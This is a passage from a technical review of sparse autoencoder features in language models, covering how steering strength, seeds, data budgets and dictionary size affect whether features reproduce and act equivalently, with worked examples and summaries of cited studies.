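| Clamp the code to 4 | 2, 4, 2, 4 | 4, 2, 4, 2 | 0.4 |
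| Add 4 units everywhere | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 |

In ordinary text, where each feature might be active on one token in 100, the error under clamping would be only about 0.005. Clamping a sparse feature is then almost the same as adding a fixed vector, so of the three methods, only multiplication depends much on when the features are active.

### The error for two directions added at equal strength

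Suppose we add α units of a feature's direction *d* at every token and, separately, α units of its match's direction *d′*. The relative error at the edited layer is

$$\frac{\lVert \alpha d' - \alpha d \rVert^2}{\lVert \alpha d \rVert^2} = \frac{\alpha^2 + \alpha^2 - 2\alpha^2 c}{\alpha^2} = 2 - 2c$$

where *c* is the decoder cosine. The strength cancels, and so does the number of tokens, because each edit is the same on every token. The result is also Li's layer error, $1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$, with the size ratio *r* and the code cosine ρ both set to 1.

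A cosine of 0.95 gives an error of 0.10, and a cosine of 0.70 gives 0.60. To meet Li's tolerance of 0.25, a pair must have a cosine of at least 0.875, so the usual matching threshold of 0.7 is too loose for this purpose. Choosing the best strength for the second feature hardly helps. It lowers the minimum cosine to 0.866 and the error at a cosine of 0.70 to 0.51.

Because 2 − 2*c* is linear in *c*, an average cosine converts directly into an average error. Song and colleagues' PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs corresponds to an average error of about 0.40. PW-MCC ignores the sign of the cosine, so the average error is higher if some of the matched directions are opposite.

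These are errors at the edited layer. Later layers can increase or reduce them, and two added vectors of equal length can change the logits by different amounts.

### Why amplification and ablation can disagree

Two features can pass a test that adds a fixed vector along each feature's direction even if they aren't active on the same tokens. Li's shuffled SAE copies are the clearest example. All of their pairs failed the ablation test, but all would pass the fixed-addition test with zero error.

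At the edited layer, few pairs of features match under ablation but not under addition. A pair that meets the tolerance under ablation at that layer must have a decoder cosine of at least 0.866, so its error under equal-strength addition is at most 0.27.

The later layers can still cause such a disagreement at the output. Suppose two features are always active together, each with a code of 3, and have the directions (1, 0) and (0.95, 0.31). A later unit changes a logit only when the second coordinate exceeds 2. The second feature normally contributes 0.93 to that coordinate. If nothing else contributes to it, the unit is off, and removing either feature leaves it off. Adding 10 units of the second direction contributes another 3.1 and turns the unit on, while adding 10 units of the first does not.

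Ablation measures what a feature contributes on text where it is active, so it is better than amplification for testing whether the model uses two features in the same way. A researcher who wants to replace one steering vector with another needs the amplification test, and may not care when either feature is normally active.

### Matching the strengths

We can match the strengths of two features by the length of the added vectors, by their effect on a chosen logit, or by setting each feature to the same multiple of its typical code. These invented features P and Q rank differently depending on the rule.

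| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Typical code when active | 10 | 2 |
| Gain in the target logit per unit added | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Gain when we add 5 units of each | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Gain when we add twice the typical code | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Units needed for a gain of 2 | 10 | 4 |

Feature Q raises the target logit more than feature P when the vectors we add have the same length, but P raises it more when we add each feature at the same multiple of its typical activation. If we instead choose the strengths so that each feature raises the target logit by 2, we have to compare their effects on the rest of the vocabulary.

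Equal length is the simplest rule for comparing decoder directions, because it does not depend on the codes. Typical codes are closer to the feature's normal use, but they reflect how the SAE was trained. For example, an L1 penalty shrinks codes, so the same feature could get a lower strength in an L1 SAE than in a TopK SAE. Maximum codes are even less reliable, because a single unusual token can set them. A pair with a cosine of 0.95 has an error of 0.10 at equal strength, but 0.52 if one maximum is 1.6 times the other.

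The best rule for setting the steering strength can also depend on how we score the output. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tried several rules in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. Scaling the strength to the size of the residual stream gave the best average score from a language model judge, while a fixed strength often gave more outputs with a clear change.

### How strength rules change comparisons

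Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, tested this choice on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They kept the SAE and a group of 6 or 12 features fixed and changed only the codes. They compared codes from the SAE's encoder with refitted codes, which used the same active features but took the non-negative values that best reconstructed the activation.

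Their main task used pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. They calculated the difference between the group's contributions in the two sentences and added it to one sentence's activations, which should move the model's preference between "is" and "are" towards the other sentence's answer. They then scaled the refit edit by one factor per input to match the encoder edit in either total length or the KL divergence it caused from the unedited output. The gap is the absolute difference between the two edits' effects on the logit difference.

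The encoder edit made Llama 3.1 8B prefer the other sentence's answer on 175 of 304 new inputs.

| Refit edit matched by | Average gap, in logits | Switches lost | Switches gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total length | 0.181 | 11 | 1 |
| KL divergence | 0.021 | 0 | 0 |

The strength rule alone therefore changed the model's preferred answer on 12 inputs. But KL matching has an advantage because it uses the outputs for the same inputs it is scored on, and those outputs include the two answers. When Zhang and colleagues left both answers out of the KL divergence, the gap was still only 0.029, although two switches were lost.

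In a second task, where Gemma 2 2B chose between "himself" and "herself", matching the edits' length separately at each token gave the closest agreement. The average gap on 24 inputs was 0.012, compared with 0.047 for KL matching and 0.085 for matching total length. The refit and encoder edits had nearly the same direction but spread their length differently over the tokens. On a larger set of 40 inputs from this task, KL matching that excluded the two answers gave a larger gap than no matching.

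Edits of equal length can also differ greatly in effect. Zhang and colleagues constructed codes that reconstruct the activation at least as well as the encoder's, to within rounding. These codes give edits that match the length of the encoder's edits at every token but are less aligned with them. On Gemma 2 9B, the average gap in effect between the two edits was 0.752 logits. Rescaling by KL reduced it to 0.028 on the 478 of 504 inputs where they found a suitable factor of at most 2. Excluding the other inputs can make this average too low, because inputs that needed larger factors generally had larger gaps.

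They also tried one factor for all inputs, chosen using sentences with different words. For the constructed codes on Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average gap from 0.876 to 0.704 but increased the gap on 216 of 346 inputs. A study that fixes the factor in advance should therefore report how results vary across inputs as well as the average.

Zhang and colleagues compared codes within a single dictionary, so their results don't show how many features recur across seeds. They also caution that an edit isn't correct just because it agrees with the encoder edit. But if the strength rule can change the outcome when the features and directions are identical, it can also affect comparisons between dictionaries.

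### Large strengths and the case for a curve

A strong edit can move the activation far from anything the later layers received in training. Suppose an activation has length 50 and we add a unit direction perpendicular to it, scaled by the edit's strength. The edited activation has a cosine of 0.995 with the original at a strength of 5, but only 0.24 at a strength of 200. Because each layer normalises its input, the original activation makes up only a small part of what the later layers process at the higher strength, and the model's output may no longer reflect the text.

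Strengthening features too much can make unrelated ones look equivalent. If two strong edits both reduce the output to the same repetitive text, their logit changes will be similar, whatever the features normally do. A random direction added at the same strength is a useful control, because it should not produce a similar logit change if the comparison depends on the feature.

For this reason, a study should report the output error over a range of strengths. The numbers below are invented. In each row, the two added vectors have the same length.

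| Strength, as a multiple of the first feature's typical code | Output error of the match | Output error of a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.2 |

With a tolerance of 0.25, the match passes at strengths up to twice the typical code and fails at four times. It passes again at eight times, but so does the random direction, so that pass is not evidence about the features. A study that tested only one strength could report a pass or a failure, depending on the strength it chose. Plotting the KL divergence from the original output alongside the error would show where the edits start to dominate the model's output.

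Steering benchmarks usually pick one strength per feature. In AxBench, a language model rates each output from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an output rated 0 for fluency scores 0 overall, however clearly it expresses the concept. With AxBench, Wang and colleagues tried six strengths per feature, chose the one that scored best on five prompts and then scored the feature on five other prompts. This avoids strengths that ruin the text, but two features can get the same score even if one needs a much higher strength.

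### Selecting features by how much they shift the prediction

Many features do little when amplified, so Wang and colleagues looked for a quick way to find those that steer well. They amplified one feature at a time after the neutral phrase "From my experience," and measured the change in token confidence:

$$\Delta C_k = C_k(p_{\text{edited}}) - C_k(p_{\text{original}}), \qquad C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_{(i)}$$

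where $p_{(i)}$ is the *i*-th highest next-token probability. Despite the name, a lower $C_k$ means a more confident prediction. They used *k* = 1, so if the highest probability rises from 0.40 to 0.80, the change is −0.69. They selected features with large changes in either direction.

The test covered 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 features, across five SAE designs and three models. The baseline uses a random sample of features. The output score, an earlier selection method, measures how much a feature promotes its own representative tokens.

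| Average steering score, out of 2 | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selection by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selection by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report a 52.52% improvement over selection by output score. That figure is the gap between the two methods' percentage gains over the baseline, averaged over the models. Based on the scores in their table, the improvement is about 30%. The new method scored lower in three of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design, most clearly for Gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, where it scored 0.143 against 0.389. Wang and colleagues tried several small sets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which probably makes the scores somewhat optimistic.

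The paper also leaves unclear which edit produced the confidence changes. The main text describes multiplying one code and leaving the other features unchanged, but the appendix describes setting all other codes to zero. The second edit removes most of the information about the phrase, so part of the change in confidence could come from that loss. If the edit was instead a multiplication, any feature that is inactive on the phrase would stay at zero.

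A change in confidence can help choose which features to amplify, but it can't establish that two features are equivalent. If one feature raised the probability of "the" to 0.80 and another raised the probability of "I" to 0.80, both would get the same score. Descriptions of features can't replace measuring their effects either. Across the 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.30, and it fell to 0.08 after features were selected by confidence.

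### Weight-regularised SAEs

Jedryszek and Crook asked whether a change in training could make features both more reproducible and better for steering. They changed the SAE loss to penalize the squared size of the encoder and decoder weights. Because their decoder directions always have length one, the penalty affects only the encoder. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70M-deduped, using three seeds.

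With the penalty, the share of features that passed Paulo and Belrose's encoder and decoder check rose from under 2% to about 35%. These percentages count only "alive" features, whose encoder row and decoder direction have a cosine above 0.1. The penalty eliminated most features, leaving 1,699 alive at *k* = 40, so the number of shared features rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

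The unpenalised SAEs were also unusually inconsistent. Fewer than 10% of their features had a counterpart with a decoder cosine above 0.7. Lim and colleagues found such counterparts in both other seeds for 64% of features, using the same layer of Pythia-70m and a dictionary half as wide. The penalty may therefore help less when the original SAE is more consistent.

It raised the average cosine between an alive feature and its nearest counterpart from at most 0.32 to about 0.7. The 2 − 2*c* formula still gives an average error of about 0.6 at equal strength, which is well above Li's tolerance.

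To test steering, they sampled 300 alive features from an SAE of each kind at *k* = 40. For each feature, they added 5 units of its decoder direction while the model generated text from three prompts. A language model judged whether the output had moved towards the feature's description.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a valid description, of 300 | 300 | 185 |
| Successful outputs | 57 of 900 (6.3%) | 72 of 555 (13.0%) |
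| Successful outputs, counting features without a description as failures | 57 of 900 (6.3%) | 72 of 900 (8.0%) |

The success rate roughly doubled among features with a valid description. The last row is pessimistic, because the judge cannot score a feature without a description, but it shows that much of the improvement depends on excluding those features. The difference between 6.3% and 8.0% could easily be due to chance.

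Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, which removes weak or redundant features. They did not train an unpenalised SAE with about 1,700 features, which would test this explanation. They also measured reproducibility and steering separately, and did not steer with both a feature and its match from another seed. Li notes that the output test could compare steering edits as it compares ablations, but neither study used it for steering.

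## When two dictionaries work equally well but their features do not match

Two SAEs can reconstruct a model's activations equally well even when few of their features match. Each may capture information that the other misses, or they may divide the same information differently. Comparing features one to one can't distinguish these cases, because the features don't match in either case.

### Two descriptions of one plane

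Suppose six activation vectors of length 1.73 lie in a plane, at the angles in the table below. Dictionary A has three features, with decoder directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Dictionary B also has three, with decoder directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. In both, each encoder row is two thirds of its feature's decoder direction, and each encoder bias is 1. A feature then has a code of 2 on vectors 30 degrees from its decoder direction, 1 on vectors 90 degrees away and 0 on vectors 150 degrees away.

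| Angle of the vector | Codes in A (0°, 120°, 240°) | Codes in B (60°, 180°, 300°) |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 1 |
| 90° | 1, 2, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 150° | 0, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 0 |
| 210° | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 2, 1 |
| 270° | 1, 0, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 330° | 2, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 2 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every vector exactly. The vector at 30 degrees, (1.5, 0.87), is 2 × (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) in A and 2 × (0.5, 0.87) + (0.5, −0.87) in B. Both dictionaries use two features per vector, with coefficients that sum to 3, so neither an L1 penalty nor a limit on the number of active features favors either one.

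The dictionaries still share no features by the usual standard, because the closest directions are 60 degrees apart (cosine 0.5). The code cosine of the closest pairs is 0.8, so by Li's formula their layer error is 2 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, far above the tolerance of 0.25. But removing all three features of A makes exactly the same edit as removing all three features of B.

The tie depends on how the activations are distributed in the plane. If they had length 2 and lay only at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, A would represent each vector with one feature and B with two, each with a code of 2. A would then have a lower loss, and every successful training run should find A or something close to it. Sparsity can therefore single out directions when the data concentrate along them, but not when the data are spread symmetrically around them.

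### How often each feature reappears

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how reliably individual features come back. Their 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 used TopK with 16,384 features, *k* = 64 and a billion training tokens each. All the SAEs saw the same activations in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. For each feature *i* of one SAE, they estimated the reappearance probability

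$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(s)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

which is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. One-to-one matching gave almost identical sets of matched features.

The estimates averaged about 0.75, but 52% of the features were stable, with an estimate of at least 0.95, and 10% were unstable, with an estimate of at most 0.05. If every feature had the same 0.75 chance of matching in each run, almost all the estimates would fall between 0.6 and 0.9. Comparing only two seeds therefore can't show whether a feature that fails to match is moderately reliable or almost never returns.

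The shares depended strongly on the type of SAE. In the table, explained variance is the fraction of the activations' variance that the reconstruction accounts for. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of *k*.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
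| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable features, which fits Paulo and Belrose's ranking rather than Song and colleagues'. They also reconstructed less of the activations, so they may avoid some instability by leaving out the parts that are hardest to learn consistently. Differences in reconstruction can't be the whole explanation, because JumpReLU with 93 active features and TopK with 80 had the same explained variance, but TopK had three times as many unstable features.

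Across other models and layers, the unstable share of TopK SAEs ranged from 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Dictionary size had no consistent effect. Increasing it from 16,384 to 65,536 features lowered the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Differences of a few points mean little, because the paper gives two sets of figures for what appears to be the main GPT-2 setting, with 9.8% unstable and 52% stable in one table and 8.0% and 45% in another.

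As Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share was still rising slowly at 10 billion tokens.

### What the unstable features do

In the earlier ablations, removing stable features raised next-token loss much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern in explained variance, averaging over ten random draws.

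This shows that unstable features matter less to a single dictionary's reconstruction. It leaves open whether the unstable features of two dictionaries serve the same function, because no test removed a group of these features from each dictionary and compared the logits.

Stable and unstable features also differ in what activates them. A language model described the features, and Gerasimov and colleagues searched the more accurate descriptions for words that might indicate a difference. "Substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. For example, one unstable feature activates on "Tor" at the start of words, and one stable feature activates on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy.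 Researchers should therefore be more cautious about relying on a single run when looking for features for word fragments than when studying phrases.

### A region that recurs when its features do not

The plane example raises the possibility that unstable features differ between runs but span the same part of activation space. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues calculated the effective rank of each group's decoder directions, which estimates how many dimensions they occupy. If $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the matrix of directions and $q_k$ is each one's share of their sum, then

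$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k\Big)$$

Effective rank equals *n* when the directions spread evenly over *n* dimensions. For samples of equal size, the effective rank was 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for the unstable features, depending on the cutoff, and about 80% for the stable features.

The region was similar across seeds, so the main dimensions of one run's unstable features also approximated the unstable features of other runs well. A linear classifier could pick out unstable features from their decoder directions alone, and it worked about as well on a new seed as on the one it was trained on. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable features it finds with the share of its picks that are correct, was about 0.7. If a tenth of features are unstable, labeling every feature unstable would score below 0.2.

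But this region has far more dimensions than a plane. An effective rank of 59–65% means roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, and even a random 450-dimensional subspace contains 59% of a direction's squared length on average, so overlap between runs should be compared with that baseline. The classifier is stronger evidence that the region is specific to unstable features, because it distinguishes them from the other features in the same space.

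Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data in 32 dimensions to see whether a shared subspace is enough to cause instability. Each vector was the sum of eight features chosen from a set of 100, where 80 had generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly in every run. The features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the space the SAEs learned for them was more similar across runs than expected by chance.

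Rotation within the plane probably isn't the only cause. If an SAE learned 20 random directions in the plane, a feature from another run would almost certainly have a neighbour within 45 degrees, which counts as a match at a threshold of 0.7. A rate of 25% suggests that the learned features also have components outside the plane, or that few of them represent the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues treat the artificial data as evidence that the mechanism can produce instability, not that it produces all the instability in real models.

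### The randomly initialised model

Reproducible features could also arise from the SAE's training method rather than from anything the language model has learned. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs in the same way on a GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of cosine thresholds, the share of stable features was much smaller than with the trained model, and most features were unstable.

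Automatic descriptions did not reveal this problem, because features from the random model could still get high scores for how well a description predicted their activity. An SAE can therefore produce features that look interpretable even when the model has learned nothing and another seed would give different features.

Gerasimov and colleagues recommend cross-seed stability as a practical filter for faithfulness based on these results. This filter can reject features that depend on the starting weights, but it can't show that the model uses the remaining features, since two runs can learn the same wrong decomposition if the training loss favours it.

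### Similar performance with much less data

SAEs that perform similarly can also learn different features when the amount of training data varies, not just the seed. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, using 5, 25 or 50 million activations. They compared each with a reference SAE of the same type trained on 500 million.

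The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Zeroing the activations increases the loss, and loss recovered is the share of that increase that the SAE avoids, here with 16,384 features and *k* = 80. The last two columns compare features with those of the 500-million reference, using Paulo and Belrose's encoder and decoder matchings.

| Training activations | Loss recovered | Both matchings agree | Both agree, with both cosines at least 0.7 |
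|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 97.9% | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 98.5% | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 98.5% | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| 500 million | 98.7% | – | – |

With a tenth of the data, the SAE recovered almost as much of the loss as the reference but shared only 29% of its features. BatchTopK SAEs on the other two models showed the same pattern, with strict match rates of 18% on Qwen3-8B and 15% on Pythia-160M at 50 million activations. ReLU SAEs had higher match rates at every budget, and on Gemma the rate rose from 28% to 47%. Other measures, such as how well single features detect a chosen concept or how accurately descriptions of features predict their activity, did not improve steadily with more data.

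The smallest SAE is further from the reference than it looks from the reconstruction scores. It fails to recover 2.1% of the loss, compared with 1.3% for the reference, so its unrecovered loss is about 60% higher. At 50 million activations, the unrecovered loss is about 15% higher than the reference's.

The comparison may also mix the effect of more data with the effect of more training steps. Ghosh and colleagues state that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each selected activation once. But at their stated batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations last only about 2,400 steps, while 500 million last about 244,000. If the smaller runs took fewer steps, some of their features may have had too little training.

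Some evidence also suggests that the SAEs shared their starting weights. The paper gives the index numbers of three pairs of matched ReLU features, and in two pairs both features have the same number. That would be extremely unlikely if the numbering were unrelated. One of these pairs has a very low cosine, and its features have different descriptions, one about the word "average" and the other about mathematical formatting. The 66.6% agreement after 5 million activations might therefore come partly from the starting weights rather than from two runs learning the same feature.

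To judge the 29%, we would also need the overlap between two 500-million-activation SAEs trained from different seeds. If those shared only half their features, we should compare the 50-million-activation SAE's 29% with 50% rather than 100%.

### What the recovery theorem requires

Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on part of the data will eventually learn the same features as one trained on all of it, under certain assumptions. Let $D_N$ be the matrix of unit-length decoder directions after training on *N* activations, and $D_{q,N}$ the matrix after training on a random fraction *q* of them. The distance between the two dictionaries is

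$$d_D = \min_P \big\lVert D_{q,N} - D_N P \big\rVert_F$$

where *P* reorders the features and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For any fixed *q* above zero, this distance approaches zero as *N* grows. The same holds for the encoder rows. The theorem needs four assumptions:

- Both runs use the same SAE design and have the same expected loss function.
- The average loss on each sample converges to the expected loss, uniformly over all settings of the weights.
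- Training gets closer and closer to the lowest possible loss on its sample as the data grow.
- Every SAE that minimises the expected loss has the same features, apart from their order, and any clearly different set of features has a clearly higher loss. This condition is called identifiability.

The first three assumptions imply that both SAEs approach the lowest expected loss, which shows only that they perform equally well. The identifiability assumption then implies that their features match, because it rules out two different dictionaries that both have the lowest loss.

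The two dictionaries for the plane show what happens without it. They have the same loss, so if A minimises the loss, B does too. Pairing each direction in A with one 60 degrees away in B gives a squared distance of 1 per pair, so $d_D$ is √3, or about 1.73. If one run finds A and the other finds B, more data from the same six vectors will never reduce this distance.

For a real language model, nobody knows all the minimisers of the loss, so identifiability can't be checked directly. Song and colleagues' uniqueness result gives conditions under which it holds, but those can't be verified on real activations either. The assumption about training is also hard to satisfy, because the loss is not convex. We would expect the plateau at 8% unstable features if part of the dictionary were not identifiable, but runs stuck in different local minima could also produce it.

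### New features and re-divided ones

When the second dictionary is wider, some of its unmatched features may contain information that the smaller one lacks, while others may divide the same information differently. Leask and colleagues distinguish the two kinds by stitching, which means inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error.

Suppose an activation has 3 units along some direction, and the smaller SAE already reconstructs them. Inserting a feature from the larger SAE with the same direction and a code of 3 makes the total 6 and raises the squared error from 0 to 9. If the smaller SAE had missed that direction, inserting the feature would have lowered the squared error from 9 to 0. Leask and colleagues call features "novel" if they add missing information and "reconstruction features" if they repeat information the smaller SAE already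 captures.

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an early account of the method, Bussmann and Leask give detailed results for two SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They inserted each feature of the 1,536-feature SAE into the 768-feature SAE, one at a time.

| Highest decoder cosine with any feature of the smaller SAE | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.7 (657 features) | 628 | 29 |
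| Above 0.7 (879 features) | 281 | 598 |

Almost every feature without a close counterpart added information. For example, the larger SAE has a feature that is active on "make sure", and its closest counterpart in the smaller SAE has a cosine similarity of only 0.35. On tokens where this feature is active, the smaller SAE's average error is 0.59 above its usual level, while the larger SAE's is 0.29 above. Inserting all 657 features without a close counterpart reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%.

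Decoder cosine is a less reliable guide to redundancy, since about a third of the features with a close counterpart (a cosine above 0.7) also lowered the error. Bussmann and Leask call this threshold somewhat arbitrary, and Leask and colleagues lowered it to 0.4 for the Gemma Scope SAEs after exploratory tests.

Reconstruction features can replace the features they resemble. Leask and colleagues linked features from the two SAEs whenever their decoder cosine similarity exceeded the threshold, then swapped each connected group as a whole. They moved step by step from a 768-feature SAE to a 12,288-feature one by adding the novel features and then swapping the groups. On average, both kinds of step lowered the error.

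Some of these groups are more complicated than one broad feature splitting into several narrow ones. In the paper's illustration, a small SAE has three colour features and three shape features, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. This lowers the sparsity penalty without adding information. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the "blue square" direction has a cosine of 0.707 with both "blue" and "square". At a cosine threshold of 0.7, all 15 features form one connected group. No single feature has an equivalent in the other SAE, but removing all six features of the smaller SAE is the same edit as removing all nine of the larger one.

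Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for "Einstein" into parts that include "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and many of the parts resembled features of smaller SAEs. They use this result to argue against canonical units, which they define as a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be split further). Smaller SAEs are incomplete because larger ones contain features that the smaller ones lack, and the features of larger SAEs are often not atomic.

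Stitching measures reconstruction error, so it tests whether the smaller SAE already represents a feature's information. To show functional equivalence, we would still need to remove each of the two connected groups separately and compare how the logits change.

### Concepts that lie on curves

Bussmann and Leask also found that their 768-feature SAE had a single weekday feature where their 49,152-feature SAE had separate features for individual days. The single feature's direction was close to the average of the separate features' directions. The larger SAE also had features that were active for several days of the week. If the model represents the days as positions around a loop, all these features could be different ways to cover that loop.

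*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* generalises this idea. It models an activation as a sum of points on a few curved surfaces, or manifolds. Each surface represents one concept, and a point's position on the surface represents the concept's value. The usual picture, in which each concept is one direction, is the special case where every surface is a straight ray.

At layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, activations for days, ages, temperatures and colours lay along smooth curves or surfaces. When the researchers moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the related output tokens changed smoothly. This is evidence that the model uses the position on the curve or surface. But the researchers chose concepts with a natural order or similarity structure, so the results don't show how much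 of the model's activity has this form.

An SAE can represent such a surface in two ways. It can use a small, fixed group of features whose directions span the surface and whose codes change with the value, or it can tile the surface, with each feature active on only part of it. The paper proves that an ideal sparse decoder will use a fixed group of *k* features if the surface lies in a *k*-dimensional subspace that exactly those *k* features span, the reconstruction error is small, and no two decoder directions have an absolute cosine of $1/(2k-1)$ or more.

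For a plane, the limit is 1/3, so all directions in the dictionary must be more than 70 degrees apart. Dictionary A fails this condition because its directions have absolute cosines of 0.5. Wide dictionaries with many similar features, like those that Lim and colleagues studied, fail it too. A trained encoder also makes errors that the ideal decoder would not.

In tests on artificial data with known surfaces, SAEs came closest to the fixed-group solution at a moderate level of sparsity. With too few active features, they used the same features for unrelated surfaces. With too many, several redundant features were active at each point, which the paper calls dilution. The right groups could still be recovered afterwards by checking which features tended to be active together and which tended to replace each other. The same method could supply groups for a functional comparison between dictionaries.

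### Three interpretations

One interpretation is that SAE features are useful but arbitrary. Dictionaries of different sizes divide the same concept differently, and a larger dictionary does not show which division is correct, because its features may be combinations that the sparsity penalty rewards. On this view, we should choose the dictionary that suits the task, as Leask and colleagues recommend, and not claim that the model contains those features.

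The high share of stable features shows that the starting weights don't determine everything, but it doesn't rule out this view, even though the share falls sharply in a random model. For example, every run of a nine-feature SAE might find "blue square", while every run of a six-feature SAE might find "blue" and "square". Both sets of features would be stable across seeds, but which set we found would still depend on the dictionary size.

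Song and colleagues argue that researchers can achieve consistency and should measure it. Their PW-MCC scores support this view. So do the results on GPT-2, where JumpReLU SAEs have far fewer unstable features than TopK SAEs at the same explained variance, which suggests that the activations alone do not make instability unavoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues also built more consistent SAEs by pooling features from several runs, removing near-duplicates and keeping the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, these SAEs had nearly the same explained variance as ordinary ones.

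| Benchmark score | Standard SAE | SAE built from recurring features |
|---|---|---|
| Concept detection with one feature | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Changing one class without affecting others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The two measures that involve removing features got slightly worse. Some features also became less reproducible during the additional training, which suggests that directions with low stability help reconstruction. The method requires several training runs, and no single-run method in the study matched its combination of stability and explained variance. The results show that a consistent dictionary can perform well, but because the method selects features for agreement, that agreement isn't evidence that they are the model's own units.

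A third view is that individual directions are the wrong thing to try to reproduce. If a concept occupies a plane or a curved surface, its subspace or shape could recur across dictionaries even though the individual directions do not. This would explain why two dictionaries can agree in their reconstructions but not in their features, why single features often steer poorly, and why the classifier for unstable directions works on new seeds.

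The evidence is stronger for subspaces than for curved surfaces. Most of the unstable features in GPT-2 concern word fragments and spelling, which have no obvious continuous order as temperatures or days do. They might lie in a shared region that represents spelling, but neither study shows that this region consists of smooth surfaces. Li also had little success reproducing one feature by combining several from another dictionary with fixed weights, although this method can fail even when the two groups of features are equivalent as a whole.

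A group ablation test on a language model could help decide between these views. We would find groups of features in two dictionaries that span the same small subspace, then compare the logit changes from removing each group with those from removing single features. If the changes matched closely between dictionaries for the groups but not for single features, the subspace would be the better unit of analysis. If they also differed for the groups, the dictionaries would differ in more than their choice of directions.

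If we removed every feature from two accurate dictionaries, the two edits would be nearly the same whatever the features were. Removing groups that span 450 of 768 dimensions could produce similar edits for much the same reason, so the test should include random groups with the same number of features and contributions of the same total size. It should also include ReLU or JumpReLU SAEs trained on the same layer, with explained variance as close as possible to that of the TopK SAEs, to separate the effects of the activations from those of the SAE's design.

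## When removing one feature changes little because others do the same work

Lamsiyah and colleagues warned that a model may still use a feature whose removal barely changes the logits. Matching features between dictionaries can't show whether the model uses the feature, because whatever compensates for its removal may be in the same dictionary or in a later layer.

### Three explanations for a small effect

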